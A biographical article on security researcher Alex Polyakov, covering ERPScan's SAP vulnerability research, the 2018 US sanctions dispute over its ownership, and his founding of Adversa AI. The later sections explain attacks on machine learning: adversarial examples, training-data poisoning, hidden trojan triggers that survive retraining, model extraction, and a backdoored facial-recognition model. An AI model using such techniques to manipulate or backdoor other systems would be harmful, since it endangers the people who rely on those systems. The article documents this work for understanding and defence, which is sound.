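# Alex Polyakov: from SAP security research at ERPScan to Adversa AI

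## From penetration testing in St Petersburg to SAP security research, to 2018

Alex (Alexander) Polyakov is a computer security researcher and entrepreneur who trained in St Petersburg. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Adversa AI, an Israeli company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses and sells software to control them. Before that he founded ERPScan, which became known for finding flaws in the business software of the German company SAP. (He is not the Alex Polyakov who runs the software firm Project Simple.) He worked first on the security of business software and then on the security of AI, both young fields, and the US Treasury sanctioned ERPScan in 2018, between the two periods. Most published accounts of his career come from Polyakov or his companies. Independent records support a smaller role for him on some points, including a claim that he co-invented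 a whole class of attack.

SAP's best-known product is enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, which manages a company's finance, purchasing, staff and production records in one place. When a factory orders steel, the same system may record the order, update the stock, book the invoice and release the payment. For a long time, companies treated the security of such systems as a matter of separating duties, so that the clerk who enters a new supplier cannot also pay it. This limits what legitimate users can do, but it does not protect against vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that let someone do what the owner did not permit, such as creating an account without logging in.

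Companies pay for penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on their own systems, to find vulnerabilities before criminals do. In a white paper, ERPScan described how an external test usually goes. The testers collect information about the target, use a flaw to get in with minimal rights, and then use further flaws to gain more rights until they control the system. A failed test proves little, since a real attacker may have more time than the two weeks a client pays for.

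### Digital Security and the idea behind ERPScan

Polyakov described his early career in an undated interview with the InfoSec Institute, a training company. The interview must date from 2012, before November, because he refers to a talk he gave in August 2011 as "last year", mentions an upcoming conference in November, and says he is helping to organise the second ZeroNights, a Russian security conference whose 2012 programme included *SSRF attacks and sockets*.

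By this account he chose information security at Saint Petersburg Polytechnic University because he liked mathematics and the course included cryptography, but cryptography did not suit him. In the evenings he worked as a system administrator for a small company. The job was dull but left him time to practise attacking and defending the company's network. A university friend then brought him into Digital Security, a St Petersburg firm that he thought was probably the first in Russia to focus on penetration testing.

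Polyakov started a research centre at Digital Security to look for new vulnerabilities and report them to the software makers. Its first series of papers, in 2007, explained how an attacker could break into an application such as an Oracle database and then take over the server it ran on. He said that only one other Russian company had disclosed vulnerabilities before, and that his was the first to set up a department for it. Nobody outside the firm appears to have checked that claim. He also wrote a book on Oracle database security, which he mentioned in a later interview, vpnMentor's *ERPScan*.

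Polyakov told vpnMentor that he first encountered an SAP system during an assessment for a client, found almost nothing published about its security, and broke in within 15 minutes, which shocked the management. After two years of similar assessments, there were so many flaws that he wanted a program to look for them, and this became ERPScan's product.

The commercial reasoning was that a company's critical data sits in its ERP system, so a spy, saboteur or fraudster needs nothing else. Yet penetration testers usually targeted the domain controller, the server that manages logins on a Windows network, and ordinary scanning tools covered operating systems, databases and networks. ERP vendors had designed their systems for internal use and later moved them to web technology, which made many reachable from the internet. Polyakov told the InfoSec Institute that most had no defence at all.

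Onapsis, which became ERPScan's main rival, made the same case in almost the same words. In January 2011 its research director, Mariano Nuñez Di Croce, called ERP systems the natural target for espionage, sabotage and fraud (Prince, 2011, *SAP Application Security Spotlighted at Black Hat DC*). Polyakov knew his work, and the reading list in Polyakov's DeepSec slides, *Attacking SAP users with sapsploit eXtended* (2010), includes "Mariano's talks" next to his own from 2009 and 2010. *SAP cyber Slapping* (Hartley, 2012), a penetration tester's guide, lists Polyakov among the people working on SAP security, along with researchers from Virtual Forge, SensePost and Rapid7.

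In the 2012 interview, Polyakov called ERPScan a subdivision of "our company", meaning Digital Security. ERPScan's later publicity, such as the company profile attached to *SAP NetWeaver AS JAVA 7.5 XXE Injection* (Vardanyan, 2016), gives 2010 as the founding year and doesn't mention Digital Security.

### The 2011 Black Hat talk

Polyakov presented his best-known early result on 4 August 2011 at Black Hat in Las Vegas, one of the main conferences for security researchers. Black Hat's *A Crushing Blow At the Heart of SAP J2EE Engine* (2011) concerned the Java half of SAP's platform, NetWeaver. This half, the J2EE engine, runs web portals and connects systems to each other. The other half runs programs in ABAP, SAP's own language, and handles most of the business processes. Polyakov and his colleague Dmitriy Chastuhin wrote in *A crushing blow at the heart of SAP’s J2EE Engine* (2011), the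 slides for their joint repeat of the talk, that administrators, testers and researchers mostly looked at ABAP. Onapsis was an exception. It had published a flaw in the Java engine eighteen months before the Black Hat talk, in *SAP J2EE Engine MDB Path Traversal* (2010), and a longer paper on the engine in July 2011.

The central attack was "verb tampering". Every request to a web server begins with a verb, such as GET, which asks for a page, or HEAD, which asks only for the header information about it. The server may do the same work for both, but it sends back no content for HEAD. In SAP's Java engine, each application has a settings file that lists the protected addresses and the verbs the protection covers. Suppose the file allows only administrators to send GET to the address that creates new users. A stranger can still send HEAD to that address without logging in, because the rule covers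 only GET. If the application handles HEAD the same way as GET, it creates the user, even though the attacker sees no result.

Arshan Dabirsiaghi had described this trick in 2008, and Polyakov and Chastuhin credited him. Few examples were known before the two searched more than 500 SAP applications for any that had the faulty rule and could also perform a damaging action without needing to return an answer. They judged about 40 potentially vulnerable. One let an outsider overwrite any file on the server. The worst case turned up during a paid penetration test of an SAP portal, where two HEAD requests were enough to create a user and make that user an administrator. Two-factor authentication didn't prevent this because the attacker never logged in.

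Before the talk, ERPScan said that more than half of SAP servers could be hacked this way. According to iTnews' *Flaw found in thousands of SAP servers*, the figure applied to servers detected by a tool ERPScan had built, which searched for SAP servers using keywords that ERPScan did not disclose. The article does not say how many servers the tool detected or how well they represented SAP servers on the internet. The figure is good evidence that the flaw was common among servers that were easy to find, but it is a weak estimate for all internet-facing SAP servers. It has no bearing on the many servers that companies kept on internal networks.

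Finkle reports in *Security expert warns of way to attack SAP systems* that Polyakov expected a fix within about a week, though Reuters could not reach SAP for comment. According to Sean Michael Kerner's *SAP Under Attack at Black Hat* (2011), Polyakov also told the audience that he was holding back other findings because of his working relationship with SAP. SAP asked the speakers not to show an example of one kind of request. In their slides, they agreed, then gave a download link on SAP's website.

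### Server-side request forgery

A year later, on 26 July 2012, Polyakov presented *SSRF vs. Business Critical Applications* at Black Hat. In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server they can reach send requests to one they cannot reach.

A hypothetical company has two servers. Server A runs a supplier portal that is open to the internet. Server B holds the accounts, behind a firewall that accepts traffic from A but blocks traffic from outside the company. The portal lets suppliers enter the web address of a catalogue, which A then fetches. An attacker enters an address on B instead. Server A sends the request, the firewall lets it through because it comes from A, and B treats it as legitimate.

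The damage depends on how much of that second request the attacker controls. *SAP Hacked at Black Hat (Again)* (Kerner, 2012) reported two cases in SAP software. In the milder one, an outsider could learn only whether a given port, or network entry point, was open on an internal machine. The serious one involved XML, a text format in which business systems exchange data. An XML document can refer to an outside resource, which an insecure program will fetch. SAP's program could do so over Gopher, an early internet protocol, and a Gopher request let the attacker control nearly all of what the first server sent to the second. An entire attack on the second server could therefore be sent inside a message to the first. The speakers called this "XXE tunneling", because this kind of reference is known as an XML external entity.

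They even found a way in that required no password. It used dilbertmsg, a test service that SAP had left in its product and that answered requests with Dilbert jokes, Polyakov told Dark Reading (*Hiding SAP Attacks In Plain Sight*, 2012). SAP was a particularly good target because some of its defences against older attacks blocked outside traffic but trusted requests from the machine itself, so tunnelling could make those attacks work again. However, Gopher could not carry certain bytes, and the attacker got only one request per session. SAP had fixed the Gopher flaw by the time of the talk and was still working on the milder one.

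### Did Polyakov co-invent SSRF?

Adversa AI's website states that Polyakov "co-invented the SSRF vulnerability class". This is hard to reconcile with the abstract of his 2012 talk, in which the speakers called SSRF a "great concept" that others had discussed in 2008, with little theory and few practical examples. They presented their work as filling that gap.

The 2008 discussion was a talk at the ShmooCon conference by Deral Heiland, then a security analyst at a large American company. The abstract of *Web Portals, Gateway To Information Or A Hole In Our Perimeter Defenses* (Heiland, 2008) proposed tunnelling requests through a web portal to query resources behind the firewall, as in the two-server example above. Other researchers at the time credited Heiland as the first. *Poking servers with Facebook* (Walikar, 2012) put him first and Polyakov second. Golovko and Vorontsov, who had no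 stake in Heiland's priority, also began their short history in *SSRF pwns* (2013) with him. They placed their own firm's combination of SSRF with XML entities at the end of 2011, months before ERPScan's talk, and they did have a stake in that date.

The flaw is older still. NIST's *CVE-2002-1484 Detail* (2003), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a web server through which outsiders could probe other machines. NIST now files it under SSRF. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses gave SSRF its own entry, MITRE's *CWE-918*, in February 2013. The entry names no inventor. It cites Heiland's talk, Polyakov's talk with Chastuhin, and a white paper that the two wrote with Alexey Tyurin, so even the 2012 research was the work of three people. Polyakov is also not the only claimant, since Infosecurity Magazine's biography *Ivan Novikov* calls Novikov, who heads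 the security firm Wallarm, "an inventor" of SSRF.

"Co-invented" is therefore wrong on the available record, unless it is meant much more loosely than it appears. Heiland's abstract does not use the term SSRF, and it would be easier to defend a claim that Polyakov helped make the idea widely known. Dark Reading credited him as the first to show the technique against business-critical applications such as SAP, and the MITRE citations confirm that specialists took the work seriously. MITRE's entry for the weakness, updated in October 2026, marks it as often prevalent in AI software and includes a flaw in a language-model toolkit that attackers exploited in April 2026.

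### Surveys, oil and gas, and ERPScan's own figures

ERPScan also tried to measure how many companies were at risk. For its first "SAP Security in Figures" report, in 2012, it combined Google searches with scans of more than a thousand companies, according to l33tdawg's *Many vulnerable SAP systems exposed to the internet* (2012). Help Net Security's *SAP security vulnerabilities, metrics and threats* reported that between 5% and 25% of companies running SAP exposed critical services to the internet, depending on the service. This was useful evidence against a common belief that SAP systems could be reached only from inside a company's network, but it was incomplete because ERPScan, by then an SAP partner, left out vulnerability data at SAP's request, as SecurityWeek noted. A second edition followed in 2013.

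In 2016 the series became the "SAP Cybersecurity Threat Report", which counted 36,000 SAP systems exposed online. Mathieu Geli, the firm's director of threat intelligence, explained in Help Net Security's *36000 SAP systems exposed online, most open to attacks* that the firm built its own probes because public scanning services did not cover SAP's proprietary protocols. The year before, Onapsis had reported that over 95% of SAP systems were exposed to flaws that could lead to a full compromise of business data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Shock report condemns SAP security*. The two figures measure different things and cannot be compared, and both came from companies that sold SAP security products.

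In 2015, Polyakov and Geli gave a Black Hat talk, *SAP Cybersecurity for Oil and Gas*, that extended the argument from data to machinery. They traced a route from the internet into the corporate network, then into the ERP system, and finally to the plant. The last stage is possible because companies want production data in their accounts. SAP sells software for this purpose, xMII, which connects the business systems to the industrial controllers. One of the speakers' examples was the metering of oil at the point of sale. They calculated that on a pipeline carrying 60,000 gallons a minute, an error of 0.1% would be worth about $50 million over a year to either the buyer or the seller.

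The speakers said that companies using SAP produced 70 million barrels of oil a day, about 75% of the world total. How much of that production an attacker could reach through SAP would depend on how each company had connected its networks. The speakers demonstrated individual steps in such an attack, for instance how someone who already had administrator rights in xMII could take control of the operating system beneath it, and they told the audience that they had more questions than answers.

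In 2012, Polyakov told the InfoSec Institute that, as co-organiser of ZeroNights, he was looking for attacks with "real impact" on unusual systems, including cars and aircraft. He was already giving the theft of oil through an obscure business system as an example. His other outside role was as president of EAS-SEC, a project on the security of enterprise applications. It began within OWASP, the open project that publishes widely used guidance on web security, and later split off because, he told vpnMentor, EAS-SEC's needs were different. ERPScan's researchers led EAS-SEC, and the firm published its own surveys as contributions to the project, so the EAS-SEC name on a report does not show that anyone outside the firm reviewed it.

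ERPScan's counts of its discoveries are also self-reported. In 2015 it reported finding more than 200 vulnerabilities in SAP products since 2007 and more than 40 in Oracle's since 2008. In June 2016 it reported more than 400 across all vendors, 200 of them in SAP. ERPScan also counted 3,662 vulnerabilities that SAP had fixed by mid-2016, which would make its own share a little over 5%. That is a lot for one small firm, though SAP's own staff and other researchers found the great majority.

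It is harder to tell how much of this work Polyakov did himself. He said in 2012 that he no longer had much time for research and mostly thought up possible attacks for his team to pursue. His RSA Conference speaker biography, *Alexander Polyakov*, credits him with over 100 published vulnerabilities and presentations at more than 60 conferences and trainings. ERPScan's 2015 slides give "60+" as the number of presentations by the whole company.

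Polyakov told vpnMentor that ERPScan had about 130 customers, mostly large enterprises, and 55 to 60 employees. SAP accounted for 90% of product revenue and Oracle's PeopleSoft for the rest; a machine-learning product came later. He said the company had its headquarters in Palo Alto, research and development in Prague, and other staff in Amsterdam, Copenhagen, Sydney and two other American cities. He mentioned no office in Russia, although SecurityWeek had described ERPScan in 2012 as a St Petersburg company. Who owned the firm, and how far it had separated from Digital Security, came into dispute when the US Treasury imposed its sanctions in 2018.

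## The US sanctions on ERPScan in 2018 and the dispute over its ownership

On 11 June 2018 the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) sanctioned ERPScan by adding it to the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons (SDN) list. This blocked any property ERPScan had under US jurisdiction and generally barred US persons from dealing with it. OFAC listed five entities and three individuals that day, including Digital Security, the St Petersburg firm where Polyakov had started out, and Embedi, a younger company that looked for flaws in hardware and smart devices.

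### The legal ground

OFAC sanctioned ERPScan under Executive Order 13694, which targets serious cyber attacks and also covers the attackers' supporters and the companies they own or control. The United States had already used the order to sanction Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB) in December 2016. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Federal Security Service Enablers*, Digital Security had given the FSB "material and technological support" and, as of 2015, had worked on a project to increase the offensive cyber capabilities of Russia's intelligence services. OFAC therefore blocked Digital Security as a supporter of the FSB, and ERPScan as a company that Digital Security owned or controlled.

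The Treasury wrote two sentences about ERPScan, giving the legal ground in the first and stating in the second that "as of August 2016" the company was a subsidiary of Digital Security. In its legal notice, OFAC (2018) used slightly wider wording, "owned or controlled by, directly or indirectly", and listed ERPScan's locations as Russia, Amsterdam, Prague and Tel Aviv, but added nothing about who held the shares.

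The Treasury's release does not mention Polyakov. The three sanctioned individuals were Aleksandr Tribun, Oleg Chirikov and Vladimir Kaganskiy, who all worked for Divetechnoservices, a supplier of diving equipment, as Euronews (2018) reported.

Of the three security firms, the Treasury's individual entries accused only Digital Security of supporting Russian intelligence. For ERPScan and Embedi, the Treasury relied on ownership or control alone. ERPScan could therefore have met the legal test even if all its work for customers was honest, provided that Digital Security owned or controlled it. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin spoke more broadly, saying that the listed entities had "directly contributed" to Russia's cyber and underwater capabilities through their work with the FSB. Nextgov/FCW's *Treasury hits infosec vendors with Russia-related sanctions* overstated the charge against ERPScan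 by reporting that all three firms were accused of supporting Russian intelligence.

The Treasury did not name the project in its accusation against Digital Security, and the same FCW report noted that it never specified what help the companies had given. The day after the listing, the vulnerability specialist avleonov objected in *U.S. sanctions against Russian cybersecurity companies* that the FSB is also one of Russia's main security regulators. It issues licences and certificates, even for Cisco products, so a Russian security firm can hardly avoid some link to it. This is a fair reason not to read too much into ordinary contact with the FSB, but it does not answer the Treasury's claim, which concerned a project to build offensive capabilities.

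### What a listing does to a software vendor

Customers keep paying for a product like ERPScan's scanner because it needs regular updates as new flaws appear. After OFAC listed the company, US customers generally could not renew subscriptions, pay outstanding bills or accept technical support. American employees could not continue working for it either, a problem for a company that gave Palo Alto as its headquarters.

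The prohibition in OFAC's notice applies to US persons. Computing's *ERPScan named in new US sanctions that claim that Russia is monitoring* overstated it as covering anyone who does business in the United States. A multinational based elsewhere still had good reason to stop dealing with ERPScan, because it might have American subsidiaries and staff, or pay its suppliers through an American bank. Computing expected US companies and multinationals to have to cancel their subscriptions, and thought this could put ERPScan out of business.

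ERPScan's customers were mostly large enterprises, which are the most likely to have American operations. The US government does not seem to have been a customer. At FCW's request, a research manager at the contracting-intelligence firm Deltek searched for federal contracts or subcontracts with ERPScan or Embedi and found none.

### Polyakov's reply

Polyakov, then ERPScan's chief technology officer, rejected the listing the same day. In Dark Reading's *US Slaps Sanctions on Five Russian Entities, Three Individuals for Cyberattacks* (2018), he said the only accusation against ERPScan was that it was a subsidiary of Digital Security. He denied this, saying that as of 2014 ERPScan was a private company registered in the Netherlands, with no connection to any other company on the list. He told Motherboard, "we don't have any ties to Russian government". He also said that ERPScan had helped software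 makers fix more than 600 vulnerabilities and had presented its research at over 100 security conferences.

He told the news site BleepingComputer, in an interview that Computing drew on, that the two firms had cut their links in 2014, except for one individual who held shares in both. This is hard to reconcile with his statement that ERPScan had no connection to the other listed companies. Computing's report does not name the shareholder or give the size of either stake, so readers cannot tell whether this person was a majority owner of both firms or a passive investor with a small share of each.

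ERPScan also published a statement on Twitter, in which it denied having worked for Russian or any other government agencies and said that it had always tried to stay out of politics (Shalev, 2018, *Two Cybersecurity Companies with Links to Israel Placed on U.S. Blacklist*). Both the company and Polyakov suggested that the real problem was that some of its people were born in Russia, but neither offered evidence for this. The Treasury had given a different reason, which company records could in principle prove or disprove.

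Soon after Polyakov's denial, Segal (2018) asked in *Cyber Week in Review*, a Council on Foreign Relations news round-up, whether the sanctions were "a case of mistaken identity". Segal did not answer the question, and the doubt rested on a statement Polyakov had given to The Register, so the round-up does not independently support Polyakov's account.

### Who owned ERPScan in August 2016?

Polyakov and the Treasury disagree about a fairly short period, since Polyakov accepted that there had been links before 2014 and the Treasury's claim concerns August 2016. Evidence from before 2014 can show where ERPScan came from but not whether the separation took place.

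Most of the evidence against Polyakov predates the claimed split. His 2012 description of ERPScan as a subdivision of Digital Security is strong evidence for that year, since he had no reason then to exaggerate or minimize the link, but it is also consistent with his later account. Motherboard found that Digital Security was the registered owner of the ERPScan trademark as of 2013, also before the claimed split. If Digital Security still held the trademark in 2018, the separation would look incomplete, but Motherboard gave only the 2013 date and did not say whether anyone had looked for a later transfer.

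The reports about Ilya Medvedovsky are harder to reconcile with a complete break. Shalev called him the founder of Digital Security, ERPScan and Embedi, although ERPScan presented Polyakov as its founder. In *Who Is Ilya Medvedovsky?*, the journalist Hettena described him as chief executive of ERPScan and Embedi, and as the present or former general director of Digital Security. Hettena cited a report by the Russian news agency TASS for the Digital Security post but gave no source for the ERPScan post.

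Medvedovsky's own posts after the listing also suggest that he was more than an outsider or a minor investor in ERPScan. He wrote that he had made enemies by exposing some 600 vulnerabilities in the products of SAP, Oracle, Microsoft and others, and that it had been only a matter of time before one of those companies lobbied against him. Polyakov gave almost the same figure that week for ERPScan alone, so Medvedovsky evidently regarded ERPScan's research as at least partly his own.

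However, all of this dates from June 2018 and concerns Medvedovsky rather than a company. If he ran or owned both firms, they would most likely be sister companies, and neither was necessarily a subsidiary of the other. The Treasury had specifically claimed that ERPScan was a subsidiary. OFAC's broader phrase, "directly or indirectly", might cover control through a shared chief executive, but OFAC did not say it relied on this. The reports also do not identify Medvedovsky as the shareholder Polyakov mentioned.

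Polyakov's main counter-evidence is the company's Dutch registration. Shalev called it ERPScan B.V. (a B.V. is a Dutch private limited company), and OFAC listed Amsterdam among the company's locations. But a Russian parent can own a Dutch company outright. ERPScan's 2016 publicity, which didn't mention Digital Security, dates from the year in question, but a firm selling security to Western customers might omit a current Russian parent as readily as a former one. A shareholder register from August 2016 would be far better evidence, and neither Polyakov nor the Treasury made one public in the 2018 dispute.

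Israel's Ministry of Defense told Calcalist, Shalev's newspaper, that its export-control agency had licensed neither ERPScan nor Embedi, which means neither firm had permission to export controlled defence technology from Israel. Both had offices in Herzliya, near Tel Aviv, and ERPScan called its office there a "Machine Learning Lab". The lack of a licence does not show whether a firm exported such technology illegally or never exported it at all, and it is not evidence of who owned ERPScan.

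Embedi faced the same accusation. Its vice president for business development, Donald Anderson, told FCW that Digital Security did not own or control Embedi. He said some Embedi researchers might have been involved in research with Digital Security, and wondered whether the US government had drawn the connection from that. ERPScan also employed former Digital Security staff, judging by the online profiles Shalev consulted. Shared staff would explain why an outside investigator might suspect common control, but people often move between companies in a small field.

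Six months later, the sanctions-research firm Kharon sided with the Treasury. Its *Global Footprint of Firms Enhancing Russia Intelligence Hacking* (2018) stated that Digital Security controlled a network of security firms operating in Europe and the United States, and that Western technology media often quoted their executives. ERPScan fits that description, but Kharon's public summary names no firm other than Digital Security and gives no ownership records.

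The Treasury published no underlying evidence. When Motherboard asked about ERPScan, the Treasury declined to comment and referred the reporter to its press release. It may have had evidence it did not release, since sanctions decisions can rest on secret intelligence. There is good public evidence that ERPScan grew out of Digital Security, and reasonable evidence that Medvedovsky still had a leading role in ERPScan in 2018. No public document settles whether Digital Security owned or controlled ERPScan in August 2016.

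### ERPScan after the listing

Published accounts do not establish when Polyakov left ERPScan, or whether the company closed, was sold or continued in some other form. Just after the sanctions took effect, Computing warned that it might go out of business. When Motherboard asked Polyakov what he would do next, he replied, "You gotta fight for your right." Hettena found some discussion on Medvedovsky's Facebook page of challenging the sanctions, but did not report a filing.

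On 23 August 2024, the U.S. Treasury alleged in *As Russia Feels Effects of Multilateral Sanctions Campaign, Treasury Takes Further Action* that people associated with the entities it had sanctioned in June 2018 had since built a network of technology companies to continue their work. It named six of these people, including Medvedovsky and Dmitriy Chastuhin, a former colleague of Polyakov. It accused them of using front companies, some registered in relatives' names, and said that Chastuhin was among those trying to establish a presence outside Russia.

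Polyakov was not one of the six, nor is he among the 24 individuals named in the notice that OFAC (2024) published for that day's action. The Treasury therefore did not accuse him of taking part in the alleged evasion, but his absence is not a finding in his favour, because OFAC does not explain why it leaves people off its list. The passage about the network does not name ERPScan and concerns events after June 2018. It shows that the Treasury still stood by its 2018 action, but adds no evidence about ownership in 2016.

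ERPScan was still on the SDN list on 23 June 2026, according to Prospector Labs' *FEOC Compliance Certificate* (2026), a private company's screening report generated from federal data. The entry still linked ERPScan to Digital Security and carried a warning of "secondary sanctions risk", which means that foreign companies could face US penalties for dealing with ERPScan. The listing does not show that ERPScan is still in business, because entries stay on the list until OFAC removes them.

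The Treasury was by then trimming its sanctions lists, and on 27 July 2026 it removed 84 entries. *Treasury Announces Second Round of Sanctions Removals, Updates in Modernization Initiative* lists "defunct entities" among the kinds removed, which could describe ERPScan. However, *US Treasury trims 84 people, firms from its sanctions list as review* (Shalal, 2026) accounts for all 84 in four categories, none of which fits ERPScan. They are 36 dead people and associated listings, 33 Iraq-related entities from the early 1990s, seven old narcotics listings related to Colombia and eight drug kingpins. The June snapshot therefore remains the latest dated evidence of ERPScan's status.

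Listed companies can ask OFAC to remove them, and since 29 June 2026 they have been able to do so through an online portal, where they can also request some of the information behind their listing. A petitioner has to show either that OFAC had too little basis for the listing or that circumstances have since changed. Polyakov's account of the 2014 separation would be an argument that OFAC had too little basis, and supporting it would require the ownership records that neither side has published.

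## The move to AI security and the founding of Adversa AI, 2017 to 2022

Polyakov was working with machine learning before the US sanctioned ERPScan. On 24 November 2017 the company announced an SAP security platform that learned from data to recognise attacks. In the announcement, *The First AI-Driven Solution for SAP Cybersecurity* (2017), Polyakov said development had taken two years.

Older security tools compare each request with signatures, which are patterns from known attacks. ERPScan argued that companies customise their business software too heavily for signatures alone to work, so its platform added a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, to look for attacks that nobody had catalogued. Another part learned each user's normal behaviour and raised an alert when suspicious events reached a set number. For example, if a purchasing clerk suddenly began copying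 payroll records, the platform might detect this even though the clerk had logged in with a valid password. ERPScan did not say how many attacks the platform caught or how many false alarms it raised, and *ERPScan releases AI-driven SAP cybersecurity platform*, a trade report in Inside SAP, included no test results.

### Securing AI instead of using it

ERPScan used AI to protect other software, while AI security means protecting the AI itself. An attacker can target the detector as well as the system it guards. An outsider could write a malicious request so that the neural network classifies it as harmless. A dishonest clerk could change habits so gradually that the platform learns to treat theft as normal.

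In 2018 Polyakov still presented himself mainly as a user of AI. His speaker biography for a Hack In The Box (HITB) security conference, HITB's *Alexander Polyakov Founder, CTO, CISO at ERPScan*, mentions applying machine learning to security problems but not attacks on machine learning. By July 2018, however, a month after the sanctions, he was already counting research papers on attacks against AI. In *How to attack Machine Learning (Evasion, Poisoning, Inference, Trojans, Backdoors)*, a Towards Data Science article devoted to such attacks, he wrote that he had collected the 2018 figures in July and expected them to at least double by the end of the year. Packt's reading list, *Further reading*, dates the article to 6 August 2019, but the passage about these figures is older.

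### Adversarial examples and other attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model produce a wrong output. In the best-known case, researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda. It still looked like a panda to people, but the model labelled it a gibbon.

This works because many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a picture has 10,000 pixels, and changing any pixel's brightness by one unit moves the model's "gibbon" score by 0.01, up for some pixels and down for others. An attacker who shifts every pixel by one unit in the direction that raises the score adds 100 to it, and nobody looking at the picture would notice. Real models are less regular, but an attacker who knows a model's inner workings can calculate how much each pixel affects the score. An attacker without that knowledge can send the model many pictures, record its answers and train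 a substitute on them. Polyakov explained that inputs that fool the substitute often fool the original too.

He also pointed out that faint noise tends to disappear when a camera photographs a real object, so he considered it more realistic, though harder, to change a small area strongly. In one such example, from Harvard's Belfer Center, a few pieces of tape on a stop sign make a self-driving car detect a green light. Polyakov cited a 2017 experiment in which researchers disguised their changes to road signs as graffiti and reported 84% success.

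According to Adversa AI's summary of a magazine interview, *Success Pitchers* (2022), Polyakov divided attacks on AI into manipulation, infection and extraction. Adversarial examples are manipulation, since the attacker changes the input but not the model. Infection corrupts the model itself, for example when a spammer slips misleading emails into a spam filter's training data. Extraction obtains something from the model, such as a copy of it or the fact that a particular person's photograph was in its training data.

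In his Towards Data Science article, Polyakov described how New York University researchers hid a trigger in a detector for American road signs. The trigger still worked after they retrained the detector on Swedish signs. Many companies download ready-made models and adapt them, so they may inherit a trigger that someone else hid.

Polyakov doubted that anyone would find a universal defence. He ended the article by saying that this inspired him, because people would have a secret weapon in any war with AI.

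### The founding of Adversa AI

Polyakov was using the name Adversa by July 2020, when the company's post *‘Protecting AI Solutions From Attacks’ at ML Conference Online* (2020) called him its founder and chief executive. A start-up database entry, *Adversa AI* (2025), gives 2021 as the founding year and Tel Aviv as the location. The company's newsletter for late April, *Towards trusted AI Week 17* (2021), carried the heading "Adversa entering the market".

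Stackforce's *Alex Polyakov*, an automated copy of a career profile, gives a later date. It lists him as an investor from September 2018 and at Adversa AI only from December 2021. He had already been publishing as Adversa AI's chief executive for months by then, so his work there must have begun earlier. The profile also dates the end of his role at an unnamed business-software security start-up, evidently ERPScan, to 2019. These accounts give no other date for his departure, and this one is weak because the profile also lists him as an investor at the time.

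His co-founder was Eugene Neelou, the chief technology officer. Both men described themselves as founders in a submission to the US government in September 2021. In November 2026, however, Adversa AI's *About us* page listed Polyakov and Daniel Rubinstein, but not Neelou, as co-founders. The 2021 submission is better evidence of who started the company, because Neelou and Polyakov wrote it in the founding year.

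Neelou is probably Eugene Neyolov, ERPScan's head of research and development in 2018. Neyolov was then leading projects on using AI to detect attacks, according to HITB's *Eugene Neyolov Head of R&D, ERPScan*. That job fits Neelou's 2021 slides, which call him a former director of "Security Research & Data Science", and the two spellings could be versions of one Russian surname. But no source states that they are the same man, and neither HITB's *Eugene Neelou CTO, Adversa* nor Analytics Insight's 2023 profile, *Eugene Neelou CTO, Adversa AI*, names his earlier employer. Polyakov's own biographies from 2021 also leave out ERPScan, so its omission from Neelou's isn't evidence that they are different people.

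### *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*

Adversa AI introduced itself on 21 April 2021 with a report, *The Road to Secure and Trusted AI*. Polyakov and Neelou led the teams that gathered 1,932 papers for it on attacking and defending AI, all from 2010 to 2019. The papers came from arXiv, an open repository that does not peer-review papers. The teams sorted them by the kind of attack, the type of data, the application and the authors' country. They left out work on fairness, general reliability and controlling superintelligent AI unless it involved an attacker.

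The number of papers rose from four in 2010 to 56 in 2016 and 1,002 in 2019, which was more than half of the decade's total. About 65% of the attacks targeted computer vision. Manipulation made up 83% of attacks, infection under 10% and extraction under 8%. Slightly more papers covered attacks (49%) than defences (47%), and the authors judged that almost none of the defences worked well. Researchers in the United States produced 47% of the work and those in China 13.5%.

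These figures measure what researchers chose to study, and the authors warned against reading them as a ranking of danger. Attacks on images are easy to carry out and make convincing demonstrations. The authors argued that other applications might be at greater risk because fewer people were building defences for them. Nevertheless, Biometric Update's *Research into making AI safe soars* reported that the firm considered computer vision the most vulnerable part of AI. It also reported 3,500 papers from the last two years, but the report's yearly counts give about 2,500 for that period. The larger figure is close to the total since 2010.

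The report contained much less evidence of real attacks. People deliberately misled an AI system in only two of the six incidents it described. Protesters in Hong Kong disguised their faces from police cameras, and Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. The other incidents included Tesla crashes and an LG home robot that stopped responding on stage, neither of which involved an attacker. The report's warning that the industry was "terrifyingly unprepared" for real-world attacks therefore rested mainly on laboratory work.

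Adversa AI's publicity went further than its report. According to the press release *Adversa releases Secure and Trusted AI report with exclusive retrospective, trends, predictions*, all 60 of the machine-learning models most common in industry had at least one vulnerability. The closest figure in the report is a count of 58 types of application that researchers had attacked at least once, which is a much weaker finding. Dark Reading's *Expect an Increase in Attacks on AI Systems* made the safer claim that research had surged while companies had done little to check their systems.

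### Talks, teaching and advice to NIST

Polyakov and Neelou presented the research at HITB's Amsterdam conference on 27 May 2021, in a talk based on almost 2,000 papers, according to *COMMSEC* (Polyakov and Neelou, 2021). They also described a job for a smart-home company that wanted to know which supplier's facial recognition was hardest to fool. Adversa tried physical disguises on several systems, and glasses and bandanas worked best, according to their slides for the talk, *The History of Adversarial AI*. The slides give no success rates and do not name the suppliers, so outsiders cannot check the result, but the case shows that Adversa was already testing AI systems for customers. Polyakov also spoke that August at HITB's Singapore conference, where he had a question session listed in HITB's *Hack At The Studio* (2021).

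He also taught an online course in which students designed tests for image-recognition systems and learned to choose defences. The description of his *Securing Your AI and Machine Learning Systems* calls it "almost certainly the first" public, hands-on course of its kind. In August 2021, HITB's *Alex Polyakov CEO, Adversa* omitted "almost certainly" and credited him with "the first MOOC on AI security" (a MOOC is an open online course), but neither source gives evidence for the claim.

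Polyakov joined the Forbes Technology Council in October 2016, according to Stackforce, before he began working on securing AI. The council is a fee-based organisation whose members can publish on Forbes's website. One council article, *Supply Chain Attacks On AI* (Forbes, 2022), is evidently his, since the author mentions "my company" and its list of six AI incidents. It warns that a supplier could train a facial-recognition model to accept one face as a universal key, then install it at hundreds of sites. Its examples of recent incidents include losses at the property company Zillow from a pricing model, though the author concedes that this case was not directly about security.

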